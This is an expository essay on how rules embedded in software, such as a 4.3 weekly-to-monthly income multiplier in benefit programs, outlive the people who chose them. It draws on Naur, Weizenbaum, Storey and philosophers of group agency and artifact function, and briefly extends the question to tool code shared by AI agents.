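# How software keeps an organization's decisions in force after its authors leave

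## How a program can hold an organization's decisions

Government agencies, banks and insurers make large numbers of similar decisions, such as who gets a grant, how much interest a customer owes and whether a claim qualifies. Since the 1960s they have moved many of these decisions into software. Somebody chooses a rule, a programmer writes it into a program, and the program keeps applying it to new cases after both people have left. In this report, *organizational intent* means the goals, rules and priorities that an organization has adopted, as distinct from those of any one member. An *embedded rule* is one that decides cases because a program executes it, whether or not anyone has also written it down elsewhere.

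Dutch student grants illustrate the change. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials at the State Student Grants Department once judged each applicant individually. They might have to guess the income of parents who ran a small shop and kept poor accounts. They could grant a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. By the mid-1960s the department had begun to use machines, at first mainly to store records and print the officials' decisions. As computers took over more steps and the number of applicants grew, the department had to turn more of the assessment into fixed rules. Bovens and Zouridis argue that system analysts and software designers are the key actors in the kind of agency that results.

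Few people would miss the sewing rule, but if a programmer had written it into the system in 1965 as a lower amount for women, the system would have kept applying it even if no official believed in it.

### A rule on paper and a rule in code

Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Income conversion*, an eligibility worker in the state's food-aid program must convert weekly income to monthly income by multiplying it by 4.3. If the rule exists only on paper, it is applied only when a worker reads it, decides that it covers the applicant, and does the multiplication. The worker may misread it, or ask a supervisor whether it fits an unusual case. If every worker forgot the rule, it would have no effect, even if it were never repealed.

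Software applies the rules in its code automatically. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularized the slogan "code is law", which means that software can constrain what people do as effectively as law can. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, he argued that because people write the code, they choose which values it enforces, and that the public should have a part in that choice.

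*Regulation by Software* (Grimmelmann, 2005) explains how such a rule operates. A programmer pictures a task as precisely as possible and writes it down as instructions, each with one fixed meaning. The programmer's role then ends, and the program decides case after case "without further human intervention". It can use only the facts the programmer thought relevant when writing it. An applicant with unusual circumstances has nobody to plead with, and if the programmer hears of the case and regrets the rule, changing the program will help only later applicants.

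Grimmelmann also points out that a clerk or a judge cannot apply a rule that nobody can put into words, which keeps rules on paper fairly simple. Software doesn't have this limit, because the rule a program applies is the entire program, and there may be no version of it that a person could explain.

In a benefits office the contrast is somewhat less sharp, because somebody has to type in the applicant's pay and first decide whether to include last month's overtime. This complicates Grimmelmann's view that software leaves no separate stage of fact-finding in which human judgment can return. The Code of Federal Regulations' rule on American food aid, *7 CFR § 273.10* (2011), requires state agencies to count future income only if they are "reasonably certain" that it will arrive. No program can apply those words directly, so either a caseworker judges the matter and ticks a box, or somebody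 has replaced the words with a test that a computer can run. Other programs only recommend a decision to an official, who signs it. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, doubts that the signature always changes much, since the official may not understand the recommendation or may lack the power to depart from it.

The slogan also does not mean that code has replaced law. In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Ződi and Bódig (2025) look mainly at technology that makes a violation impossible, such as a golf cart that cannot leave its path. They accept that such control bypasses the interpretation on which written law depends, but they expect a shifting balance between different ways of guiding behavior and caution against overstating how new this is. If a benefits statute requires one calculation and the program performs another, the statute binds the agency, but applicants are subject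 to the program's result until somebody notices the error.

### One line of code and its possible origins

An invented case makes the rest easier to follow. Suppose that a benefit is open to people with a monthly income of at most $2,590, and that an applicant earns $600 a week. Months do not contain a whole number of weeks, so someone has to pick a way of converting. Multiplying by 4.3 gives $2,580, and the applicant is eligible. Multiplying by 52/12, the number of weeks in a year divided by the number of months, gives $2,600, and the applicant is not. In pseudocode, an informal notation that resembles a program, the generous version of the rule is:

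```
monthly_income = weekly_income * 4.3
if monthly_income <= 2590:
    approve
else: refuse
```

The multiplier 4.3 in effect treats a year as 51.6 weeks long. It puts the cut-off at about $602.33 a week, compared with about $597.69 using 52/12. The choice changes the outcome only for people between those two amounts, which are less than five dollars apart. That is probably one reason a choice like this could stay in a program for decades without anybody asking about it.

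The limit and the applicant are made up, but states do use different multipliers. The 2011 federal regulation lets a state agency multiply weekly income by 4.3, use the conversion standard from the state's own public assistance program, or use the exact monthly figure if it can be anticipated. Virginia uses 4.3, so the applicant would qualify. Texas uses 4.33 under the Texas Administrative Code's *Projecting Future Household Income*, for an income of $2,598, and would refuse the applicant. Massachusetts uses 4.333, according to Mass Legal Services' *How does DTA calculate my income for each month?*, for an income of $2,599.80. Pennsylvania's handbook uses 4.0, for an income of $2,400, and FRAC, an American anti-hunger organization, reprints the passage as a model for other states.

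A programmer might open the file thirty years later and find the number 4.3. The number could have got there in at least four ways.

The multiplier may come from **the law**. If the legislature or a regulator set it at 4.3, the programmer copied that number, and the agency has no authority to change it.

It may be **agency policy**. Where the law allows several methods, as the federal regulation does, managers choose one, perhaps to favor low-wage workers or to match another program. Their successors can change that choice.

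It may be **a programmer's interpretation**. Suppose the statute contains only the words "monthly income" and no manager ever considered weekly pay. The program still needs a number, so the programmer supplies one. According to Hildebrandt, this happens regularly because a computer can only draw conclusions from terms with a precise scope, so whoever translates a legal norm into code has to interpret it to remove its ambiguity. Officials and courts interpret and apply a written law case by case after it is enacted. In Hildebrandt's account, enactment, interpretation and application happen at once in code-driven law. The second line of the pseudocode contains another example of interpretation. Its `<=` admits a person with exactly $2,590, whom `<` would turn away. People easily confuse "below the limit" with "up to the limit" in conversation, but the programmer has to choose one.

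Finally, it may reflect **a limit of the machine**. Perhaps the agency's policy was always 4.333, but the original system stored multipliers with only one digit after the decimal point and dropped the rest.

The line of code is identical in all of these histories, so nobody can tell from the number alone who chose it or who would now have to agree to a change. Guessing from how a detail looks is also risky. *Averaging Income*, in the New Hampshire Code of Administrative Rules, requires income to be carried to two decimal places and not rounded. A programmer who found a program doing this might well put it down to old hardware or personal taste.

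### The year 2000 problem

The two-digit year is the best-known embedded rule that began as a limit of the machine. Memory was extremely expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers stored 1968 as 68 and left the 19 implied. They expected the shortcut to disappear as owners replaced their equipment and programs, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. But old programs survived under layers of updates, and newer ones had to exchange data with them, so the format stayed in use long after memory became cheap. The Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem* adds that designers of then-recent systems used two digits out of habit.

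Programs that stored years as two digits could miscalculate with dates after 1999. A loan from July 1998 to July 2005 runs for seven years, but a program that subtracts 98 from 05 and ignores the minus sign gets 93, one of the wrong answers in the Senate committee's example. A lender could then charge interest for the wrong number of years. No lender had decided to count years this way. The error resulted from shortening the year to save space, which had made good sense when programmers first did it.

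The repair was so large mostly because staff had to search for the dates. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a US General Accounting Office guide for federal agencies, describes government systems then 20 to 25 years old, poorly documented, and often written in old or obsolete languages. A single program could run to millions of lines, and staff had to examine all of them. Everybody at least knew what the fault was and on what day it would matter, whereas the 4.3 in the benefit program has no such deadline.

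### Behavior, structure and reasons

People who ask whether a decision has survived in software may mean different things. One is the program's *behavior*, which is the result it gives for each input, such as approval for an input of $600 a week. Another is its *structure*, which is how programmers have divided it into parts and which parts depend on others. The 4.3 might sit in one shared component that the food, childcare and housing programs all use, or programmers might have copied it into twenty places. A third is the *reasons*, or *rationale*, which include why the number is 4.3 and not 52/12, and whether anyone wrote this down or merely remembers it.

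A program's behavior, its structure and the reasons behind it can be lost separately. An agency that rewrites its system in a modern language may keep the behavior the same to the cent but discard the old structure. Retiring staff leave the behavior and structure unchanged but may take the only account of the reasons with them. A short comment beside the line, naming the regulation behind the 4.3, would preserve one reason with almost no effort, as long as somebody updates it when the regulation changes.

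Different bodies of research deal with a program's structure and the reasons behind it. On structure, Conway's law is the claim that a system copies the lines of communication in the organization that designed it. On reasons, the computer scientist Peter Naur held that the knowledge needed to modify a program sensibly is in the minds of its programmers.

A *legacy system* is software still in use that is hard to change because its technology is old or because knowledge of it has been lost. Many such systems are written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018) quotes Bill Hinshaw, who started programming in the early 1960s and had to get an organization's rules from its staff while he was still learning what its business was. The article reports that many companies no longer know exactly how their systems run, because those rules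 are now in up to tens of millions of lines of code. Several of the people interviewed sell services for old COBOL systems, so they may make the problem sound somewhat worse than it is. But the article also gives a technical reason for the difficulty. Early COBOL let any part of a program change any variable, so a programmer cannot be sure what one passage will do without reading the rest.

A *forgotten choice* is an embedded rule that somebody once chose but that nobody now in the organization can explain. Even a program from last year may be full of forgotten choices if a contractor wrote it and left, while a forty-year-old program can have a well-kept record of its reasons.

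### The same question for AI agents

An *AI agent* is a program that pursues a task over many steps by itself, for instance by searching files, running commands and writing code. Agents are now usually built around a language model. A group of agents that share tasks, tools or instructions is an *AI collective*. Its members may be replaceable, like an agency's employees. An operator can end one agent's session or swap in a newer model, and the shared material stays. That material includes *tool code*, the programs, scripts and saved skills that agents call to do their work, and *instruction files*, texts such as a system prompt or a project guide that an agent reads before it starts.

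An instruction file resembles the rule in the Virginia code, because an agent has to read and apply it, and may do so differently each time. Tool code, by contrast, runs without an agent having to interpret it. Suppose one agent writes a small script that converts weekly to monthly income, picks 4.3 as the multiplier because it needs some number, and saves the script for general use. Later agents can call the script thousands of times without reading it. We would have to look at what agents write and reuse to know whether AI collectives build up forgotten choices in this way, since the analogy with a benefits office does not settle it.

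The evidence is of several kinds. Theoretical work covers what programmers know and what it takes for an organization to have a goal. Statistical studies compare the structure of software with that of the organizations that produced it. Version histories show how long individual lines of code last, but usually not why anyone wrote them. Experiments in which several people program the same law come closest to isolating the programmer's interpretation. Auditors and courts have examined real tax and benefit systems, often because something had already gone wrong, so their cases are not a random sample. Attempts to recover rules from old code test more directly how much a later reader can recover. The studies of AI agents are the most recent, too recent to have followed any tool code for thirty years.

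## Why the reasons behind a program are lost when its authors leave

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that programmers cannot write down the knowledge that matters most for changing a program, so an agency would still lose it even if it asked them to document everything they know before they retire. He thought most people saw programmers as producing texts, namely the program and its manuals and specifications, but he regarded these as secondary. In his view, programmers mainly build their own understanding of how the program deals with some activity in the world. This understanding, which he called a theory, lets them explain, justify and sensibly modify the program.

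### Naur's two cases

In one case, Group A had written a compiler for a programming language, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can execute, and it worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer, and decided to start from A's. Under a contract between the groups, A gave B the annotated program text, a good deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

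B drew up proposals for adding the new features and sent them to A for review. In several major cases, A found that the proposals didn't use facilities already in the compiler, but instead added patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. A's members saw the problem instantly and could suggest simple solutions within the existing structure. B already had documentation that discussed those facilities at length.

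With this help B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in B's organization later took over the compiler without guidance from A. After about ten years, a member of A learned that its original structure was still visible, but that additions of many kinds had made that structure useless.

The other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. Its producer adapted each installation to the customer's sensors and displays. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on the system full time for several years, starting while it was being designed. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they already knew and from the annotated program text, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. The programmers who ran particular installations had documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they regularly ran into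 problems. The fault-finders traced these problems to a poor understanding of the documents and easily resolved them.

### Ryle's notion of a theory

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who began with skills such as telling jokes, speaking grammatically or fishing. Someone who fishes intelligently does it well, notices and corrects mistakes, and learns from watching other people. Ryle denied that this has to involve following rules, because at some point a person must be able to act without them. People can follow a rule well or badly, so if all intelligent action came from rules, a person would need further rules for applying the first ones, and so on without end.

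Having a theory of something, even of where to put the furniture, takes more than skill. A person with a theory can also explain what they are doing, answer questions about it and argue for it. Knowing the general laws is not enough either. A student who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration does not have Newton's theory of mechanics until they also see how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and can recognize other cases like them.

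Naur lists three abilities that programmers gain from having the theory of a program and that its documentation cannot fully supply. The first is explaining how the program relates to the world. These programmers know what each part of the text handles, and whether and where the program handles a particular part of the world. Most of the world is irrelevant to a given program, but only somebody who understands the wider situation can decide what to leave out. In the benefit program with the 4.3 multiplier, this might include knowing that the designers had regular wages in mind and never considered people paid by the delivery.

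The programmers who wrote a program can explain why each part is as it is. They may cite a design rule or an estimate, but someone had to judge that it was relevant. Naur holds that such a judgment always rests ultimately on the programmer's direct, intuitive knowledge.

Finally, programmers who understand a program can respond well when somebody asks for a change. Suppose the benefit program has to start handling people who are paid every two weeks. A programmer who understands it sees that this is the same problem as weekly pay and halves the weekly multiplier of 4.3 to get 2.15. A newcomer might add a separate calculation that multiplies by 26/12, which looks just as reasonable. Someone earning $1,200 every two weeks would then have a calculated monthly income of $2,600 and be refused, while a colleague earning $600 a week would have one of $2,580 and be approved.

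To make the better change, the programmer has to see that a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur compares this to recognizing faces, tunes or the taste of a wine, which people can do without being able to state their criteria. Criteria that nobody can state can't be written in a manual, and his claim that documentation must always fall short depends heavily on this point.

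### Dead programs that still run

Naur describes a program as alive while a team that has its theory controls it, including every modification. The program dies when that team breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results. Its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. An agency could run dead benefits software for twenty years without noticing, as long as nobody needed to change the rules.

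New programmers can keep a program alive only if they work closely with people who already have the theory. Naur compared this to learning to write or to play an instrument, which students have to practice under supervision. He concluded that managers should stop treating programmers as easily replaceable and give them permanent positions, with a status like that of engineers or lawyers. He expected some trouble even in a team that never broke up, as people with different backgrounds replaced one another.

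Naur uses the term revival for a new team rebuilding the theory of a dead program. He says that doing this from the documentation alone is "strictly impossible", but that new programmers will rarely have to, because they will almost always know something of the original team's theory. In practice, he expects revival to be costly and to produce a theory that may differ from the original and not quite fit the program text. He would rather let the new team discard the old program and solve the problem afresh, which he thinks would cost no more and possibly less.

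That advice assumes somebody can still say what the problem is. For a compiler, the language definition largely describes it. But if the program is the only remaining evidence that managers once chose a multiplier of 4.3, discarding the program also loses their choice. The new team would pick its own multiplier, perhaps without realizing there had been anything to decide.

### Could better records have been enough?

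Naur's two anecdotes cannot show that documentation could never be enough. He knew the cases from his own experience or from people directly involved, but he does not name the organizations or reproduce any of the documents. Nobody gave a comparable group better records to see whether it would do better. The fault-finders at the monitoring company had worked on the system full time for years, so their advantage may have come from practice as much as from contact with its designers. They also relied on the annotated text, so written material evidently helped. Naur complains that people recommend programming methods without testing them in controlled experiments, and the same complaint could be made about his own view. Later studies of developer turnover measure the effects of departures more directly.

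The compiler case is better evidence, but for a narrower claim. Group B had the relevant pages and did not see how they applied to its problem. This fits what Naur writes about recognizing similarities, but it doesn't show that people cannot write down their reasons. In administrative software, many choices ultimately rest on a statute or a manager's decision rather than a programmer's intuition. A single sentence could record that a director chose 4.3 to match another program, and a successor could use it without meeting the director.

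Ryle's argument about rules is also not enough to establish Naur's conclusion. It shows that a text is useless to a reader who lacks the ability to apply it. But the reader may have gained that ability elsewhere, for instance by working on another state's benefit system, and the argument gives no reason to think it must come from the original authors.

A rival school of thought goes back to the computer scientist Donald Knuth and his idea of literate programming, in which the programmer writes an essay and the code together. The idea influenced many tools, though software development never came to center on prose as Knuth had hoped. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (Burke, 2026) presents literate programming as a direct competitor to Naur's view, since its followers hold that well-written prose can convey the theory of a program. Burke has built a language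 that keeps explanation, code and tests in one file, but has left experimental evaluation for later, and there is little evidence on this side of the dispute either.

Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, makes a stronger claim for the program itself. He and Naur both draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that theories and arguments can exist apart from anyone's mind. Naur thinks the programmer's theory is such an object, but that no text embodies it. Monperrus agrees with Popper that books and libraries hold such knowledge, and adds that code does too, with the advantage that a machine can check it.

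His example is a small, made-up program that calculates a radiation dose. Comments in the program trace the number for how strongly water weakens the radiation to a physics reference table. Another number, for the output of one treatment machine, comes from a dated measurement with a detector. A test repeats the measurement and fails if the calculated dose is off by 2 percent or more. A stranger could learn from this file where both numbers came from, and would find out if the machine's output had drifted.

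This is a good reply to Naur where the program describes something people can measure, but no measurement can establish whether an agency should multiply by 4.3. A programmer could write a test that checks that $600 a week converts to $2,580 a month, and it would fail if anybody switched to 52/12. But unless somebody adds an explanation, the test doesn't record who wanted 4.3 or whether they still would. A later programmer who sees it fail may put the old number back, so a test like this can make a forgotten choice harder to remove.

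Naur could answer that B's records were already good. More records would have given B more to search through, and B would still have had to judge which pages were relevant. He could also say that people who succeed with records alone have built a new theory, which may agree with the old one on every test and still lead them to make different changes. But this makes the impossibility claim hard to test, because he could credit any successful revival to a new theory or to leftover knowledge of the old one. Researchers could test the weaker claim that working from records alone is slower and less reliable than working with the authors, and the compiler case gives it some support.

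### Systems that outgrow their users' understanding

*On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) described a similar loss thirteen years before Naur's paper, with more attention to the people who depend on the programs. Joseph Weizenbaum taught computer science at MIT and had written ELIZA, an early chatbot. Earlier, he had helped develop a system for processing the Bank of America's checks, according to *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on his work. By 1972 he was worried about very large government and military systems, such as those used to select targets in Vietnam. Teams often took years to build them, and most of the original programmers had moved on by the time anybody used them.

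Weizenbaum wrote that, as a result, people make decisions using rules that nobody explicitly knows, and they become unable to change those rules because a substantial modification to a system they don't understand will very likely stop it working. He mentioned the operating systems of certain large computers, which nobody liked but too many people depended on. He called such systems "immune to change", which is too strong as a general description. Before 2000, staff modified a great many old and poorly documented programs, although they were looking for one known fault.

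Weizenbaum also compared these systems with older kinds of authority. His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could read what was written, imagine the person who wrote it, and disagree with that person's values. He thought that the Pentagon's systems had, in a real sense, no authors. Somebody must have typed the 4.3, but a manager who cannot find out who chose it, or why, cannot examine the reasoning behind it.

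Weizenbaum did not think all large programs were like this. His counterexample is Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. If its users think an answer is wrong and there is no programming error, they disagree with a mathematical theory, which they can look up. He worried about programs that were patchworks of techniques with no such theory behind them. His article is an essay and does not examine any one system in detail, so it gives little idea of how many systems had reached that state.

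Rosenberg (1980) developed the idea further in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised at MIT. Rosenberg points out that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. The clerks who use an airline reservation system every day may find it clear, while the analysts who have to modify it do not. Users of MACSYMA, another mathematics program, can catch a wrong answer without seeing the code if they know calculus. Anyone can study that theory, whereas the theory Naur describes is in the programmers' heads. But catching an error doesn't show anyone how to repair the program. If the repair is too difficult or expensive, people have to give up the system or adapt to its quirks, and Rosenberg thinks they often depend on it too much to give it up.

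Many organizations have no established theory like calculus to check their programs against. Rosenberg reports that when designers set out to computerize the Bank of America's work in the late 1960s, they found that no organized set of rules fully governed banking. Staff had handled unusual transactions informally, often case by case. The bank had to establish rules for the computer to follow, which changed how it made decisions. The designers may have been the only people who ever knew the reasons for some of these rules.

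Rosenberg mainly argues that incomprehensible systems force people to trust them, because users who cannot check the output against a theory have to accept it on faith. Checking it by hand is rarely practical. Rosenberg cites a remark by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, that an employee cannot spare a week for something a computer does in five minutes. A formal proof would help only partly, since it shows that the program meets its specification, which may not express what anybody intended. The thesis draws mostly on published work and on conversations with computer scientists, most of whom had a favorite example of an incomprehensible system. The problem was evidently familiar to them, but this doesn't show that trust in these systems was usually misplaced.

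### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

A team can lose its program theory without anybody leaving. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes students building a product in an entrepreneurship course who got stuck in week eight, when simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey met them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

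Margaret-Anne Storey, a software researcher at the University of Victoria, distinguishes three kinds of debt. *Technical debt* is an established term for shortcuts in the code that make a program harder to change later. *Cognitive debt* resides in people and is the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. Storey equates this understanding with Naur's theory, but adds that no one person needs to have all of it. *Intent debt* is the lack of recorded goals, constraints and reasons to guide how software changes. It takes the form of missing, incomplete or outdated documents, tests and other records. Naur treated documents as secondary, but Storey regards written reasons as essential, both for programmers and for AI agents that work on the code.

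In Storey's account, each kind of debt can make the others worse. If nobody records what a system is for, newcomers misunderstand it. People who don't understand a system cannot write down its purpose and are more likely to change it badly, which makes the code harder to understand. In the benefit program, for example, if nobody recorded why the multiplier was 4.3, a newcomer might use 26/12 for people paid every two weeks. The next programmer would find two inconsistent calculations and be unable to tell whether the difference was intentional.

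Storey expects generative AI to shift the balance between these debts. It may help teams clean up their code, but programmers who accept generated code may not form even the partial understanding they would need to write it themselves. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) examines how software engineers discuss this problem.

A team can often repair messy code years later because the code is still there, but the reasons behind it may not be. Storey recommends recording reasons when people make the decision, since recovering them later can be difficult and sometimes impossible. The line containing the 4.3 doesn't show where the number came from, and the alternatives that people rejected may have left no trace in the code. Somebody can always think of a plausible reason afterwards, or ask an AI model for one, but may have no way to check it. Storey warns that generated documentation can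 make a team seem to understand what it doesn't. "Debt" is a slightly misleading word for lost reasons, since one can normally pay a debt late.

Some practitioners doubt that any of this recording is worth the effort. They argue that a team only needs to know what to change next and can reconstruct whatever else it needs. Storey treats the question as unsettled, which seems fair because the model is a framework for thinking about software. It has no unit for cognitive or intent debt, and Storey doesn't estimate how strongly one kind of debt leads to another. The article does suggest things teams could track, such as how long newcomers take to become useful and how few people hold the important knowledge. It also suggests regular audits of the gap between documented intent and what the software does, which a team can only carry out if somebody has documented the intent.

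## Whether a rule left in code is still the organization's goal

An organization may keep applying a rule when nobody there knows the reasons for it anymore. Suppose managers at a benefits agency chose the 4.3 in 1985 so that slightly more low-paid workers would qualify. They have all left, and nobody at the agency knows the number is in the program. The program still approves the applicant who earns $600 a week. Does the agency still have the goal of favoring low-paid workers, or does it just run a program that happens to favor them?

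Whether a rule left in code is still the organization's goal could depend on what the people who chose it wanted, what the present members accept, or what role the rule plays in the organization's work. Philosophers have written about all three, but mostly in separate debates about corporations and manufactured objects, so applying their views to a line of code takes some extrapolation.

### What a group needs in order to have goals

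List (2021) holds that organized collectives such as corporations, courts and states can function as intentional, goal-directed agents, though some people would deny that an agency can have goals, since only people want things. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed this view of collectives in a 2011 book. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit count something as an agent if it has beliefs or other representations of the world, has desires or preferences, and can process both and act on them. These conditions concern what the representations and preferences do, and leave open what they are made of.

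In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) describes a robot that stands bottles and cups upright on a table. It has to detect which ones have fallen and adjust to their size, shape and distance. A sunflower reliably turns toward the sun, but Pettit does not count it as an agent because it copes with so little variation. Groups can fall short in a similar way. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a child act together, but nothing about the group settles what it would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff. A company or a church has procedures for working out what to do in new circumstances, and these keep operating as its personnel change.

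On this account, code can be part of what realizes a group's goals. An agency's database represents who earns what, and its programs turn those records into approvals and payments. Clerks with filing cabinets could do the same work, and it would be odd if the agency lost a goal by replacing them with a program that made the same decisions. But a part of an agent need not be one of its goals. The line containing the 4.3 is, by itself, closer to the sunflower, because it multiplies by the same number whatever happens to wages, the law or other benefit programs. If the line serves a goal, that goal belongs to a larger arrangement that would adjust the number when it stopped working.

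Pettit also allows that groups have attitudes nobody has stated. If a group has endorsed one claim and agreed that it implies another, we can expect the group to accept the second. The agency's income limit of $2,590 a month doesn't imply the 4.3 in this way. It commits the agency only to *some* way of converting weekly pay and gives no reason to prefer 4.3 to 52/12, so we can make sense of the limit without supposing that the agency prefers 4.3.

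### What the authors wanted

Perhaps the rule still expresses what its authors wanted. We would then need to know which authors count, because a programmer's private preference is not an agency's goal. One answer comes from the philosopher Peter French, who argued in 1979 that a decision can express a corporation's own intention when it goes through the corporation's internal decision structure. This structure consists of a chart of who holds which position and rules for recognizing when a decision is the corporation's and not just an individual's.

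On French's account, the benefit program's multiplier of 4.3 became the agency's choice if managers with the power to set it approved that number. One could add that it remains so until somebody with the same power reverses it, as a statute stays in force until the legislature repeals it. If a programmer supplied the number and no manager saw it, the agency never chose it, unless it had left such details to its programmers. Critics object that the official structure often doesn't match how corporations really make decisions. That could easily be true of software, since a manager may sign off on a whole system without noticing the multiplier.

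People's intentions are also hard to recover from what they made. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that objects can embody political aims. His best-known example was about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses had built over his parkways. According to Winner, Moses made them too low for buses to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. If so, the overpasses would continue to exclude them after Moses lost the power to do so himself.

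Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced this story to two interviews in a 1974 biography of Moses and found no earlier source for the motive. One interview was with an engineer who had worked for Moses, and the other was with a regional planner who had become suspicious, bought a yardstick and measured one bridge at eleven feet at the curb. Joerges also pointed out that American parkways, with apparently one exception, excluded buses and trucks anyway, so Moses could hardly have let buses in. Raising the bridges would have been expensive, and people could reach Long Island's beaches by other routes.

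This does not entirely clear Moses. The engineer's recollection is some evidence against him, and Moses also vetoed a railroad branch to Jones Beach, which his biographer took as another attempt to keep poorer families out. But several histories could explain the height of the bridges, just as several could explain the 4.3. Joerges also shows how a story about motives changes as people repeat it. In a version told by Joerges's former assistant, the parkways had become the only roads to the beaches and Winner had discovered the low bridges himself. An agency that relies on staff to remember why a rule exists could end up with a similarly altered explanation.

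In *A Baleia e o Reator*, a preface to a later edition of the book that reprinted his essay, Winner kept the example and asked what other "underhanded schemes" are hidden in hardware and software. But his general claim doesn't depend on schemes. The original essay argued that in the most important cases, earlier choices had already made a technology favor some people's interests, so the result is neither simply intended nor unintended. The 4.3 might favor people with weekly pay in this way without anybody having aimed at it.

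Even when the original intention is clear, it may no longer apply to anything. *Which politics for which artifacts?* (2004), by the sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour, describes his apartment building in Paris. The owners have a wide staircase with a lift, while the students in the old servants' rooms climb six stories on a steep, narrow staircase. The architects wanted to separate servants from the families they worked for. There are no servants now, and the stairs separate students from owners, which the architects never anticipated. The managers of 1985 might likewise have been thinking of factory workers, and the 4.3 might now mostly help people who deliver food for an app.

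### What the present members accept

Pettit puts more weight on a group's current members. In his view, people form a group agent only by going along with the roles its organization gives them and accepting that others do the same. They must do this intentionally, but they need not do it voluntarily or even willingly. A worker may take a job because the alternative is starvation. They also need not do it deliberately. If I go climbing knowing that it endangers my health, I put my health at risk intentionally in a weak sense, even if I regret the risk. A caseworker who knows about the 4.3, dislikes it and keeps processing applications has silently accepted it in much the same way.

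A caseworker who has never heard of the 4.3 can't have knowingly gone along with it, but has accepted the program as a way of deciding cases. Pettit doesn't require members to understand their organization well, as long as they assume that it has more or less reliable procedures. It is harder to say whether accepting a procedure means accepting every rule in it. If I sign a contract without reading it, the small print may well bind me, but it would be strange to say that I wanted what it contains.

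In Pettit's discussion of control, whoever speaks for a group can decide each matter directly, or can let routines run and stand by to intervene if problems arise. A routine can therefore belong to the group even if nobody is attending to it. Whether the 4.3 is under standby control depends on whether anyone who could act would learn of a problem with it. Applicants who lose money because of a rule may complain, but those whose results change because of the 4.3 have no reason to, since it is more generous than 52/12.

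We also can't find out what a group accepts just by counting its members' opinions. Suppose that, of three managers, A and B think the benefit program should use the same multiplier as the childcare program, while B and C think the childcare program uses 4.3. Each claim has a majority, but only B believes both, so the managers would vote two to one against the combination. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. His solution is for groups to check their votes for conflicts and resolve them, which can mean adopting a view that most members reject.

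Someone would have to check rules in code in the same way. If nobody knows that a program multiplies weekly pay by 4.3 and pay received every two weeks by 26/12, nobody can notice the conflict and decide which multiplier to give up.

### What the rule does

Another approach is to look at what the rule does for the organization, regardless of what anybody thinks. Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, calls handing a task to an object *delegation*. A building's owners can keep the cold out by training every visitor to close the door, by hiring a porter, or by fitting a hydraulic door closer. The porter needs continual supervision, but most of the work on the door closer is over once it is installed. The closer also makes the door hard to push open. Latour's grandmother and small nephews couldn't open it unaided, though presumably nobody set out to exclude them.

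Latour suggests finding out what an object does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without the line containing the 4.3, a caseworker would have to convert every weekly income by hand. A line containing 4.333 would save the same work, so the exercise explains why the program needs a multiplier but not why that multiplier is 4.3.

Philosophers disagree about how an artifact gets its function. In *Artifacts and Their Functions*, Eaton (2020) rejects the common view that the maker's intention determines it, partly because putting a person's goals into an inanimate object would take something like magic. Makers can also be wrong about what their products will be for. Edison saw the phonograph as a tool for dictation, among other uses, and reproducing music was almost an afterthought. Eaton also denies that an artifact's function is simply whatever people use it for or whatever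 it happens to do. In one survey, only one paper clip in ten held papers together, and a steel belt buckle may stop a bullet without that being its function.

Eaton instead adapts an account of biological function from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. On this account, a thing's function is the effect for which people selected earlier things of its kind. The function can change even if the form does not. Breeders originally selected basset hounds for long ears because the ears trap scent, which helps in hunting small game. Americans stopped hunting with bassets long ago. Breeders still select for long ears, but now they do so because people find them cute, so the ears' function has become looking cute.

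So it matters why the 4.3 has survived. If managers reviewed it every few years and kept it to help low-paid workers, then helping them is its function, whoever first chose it. If nobody ever reviewed it, its survival is no evidence that it serves a purpose. Programmers who rewrite an old system may also keep 4.3 because any other number would make the new results differ from the old ones. They would then be selecting it for matching the old program, so its function would be continuity rather than helping low-paid workers.

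In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) doubt that function is the right basis for understanding artifacts, and start instead from people's plans for using them. A caseworker's plan is to enter the applicant's pay and read the decision, so the 4.3 isn't part of the plan even though it affects the decision.

### Can a group have a goal that nobody can reconsider?

One objection to counting a forgotten choice as a goal is that a goal has to be open to revision for reasons, and nobody can offer or weigh a reason against the 4.3 if nobody knows it is there. Pettit's account partly supports this objection. He requires a group agent to update its attitudes as circumstances change, and he rejects voting procedures that would leave it with irrational attitudes and impervious to criticism. If the objection holds, the 4.3 is a fact about the agency's equipment rather than one of its goals.

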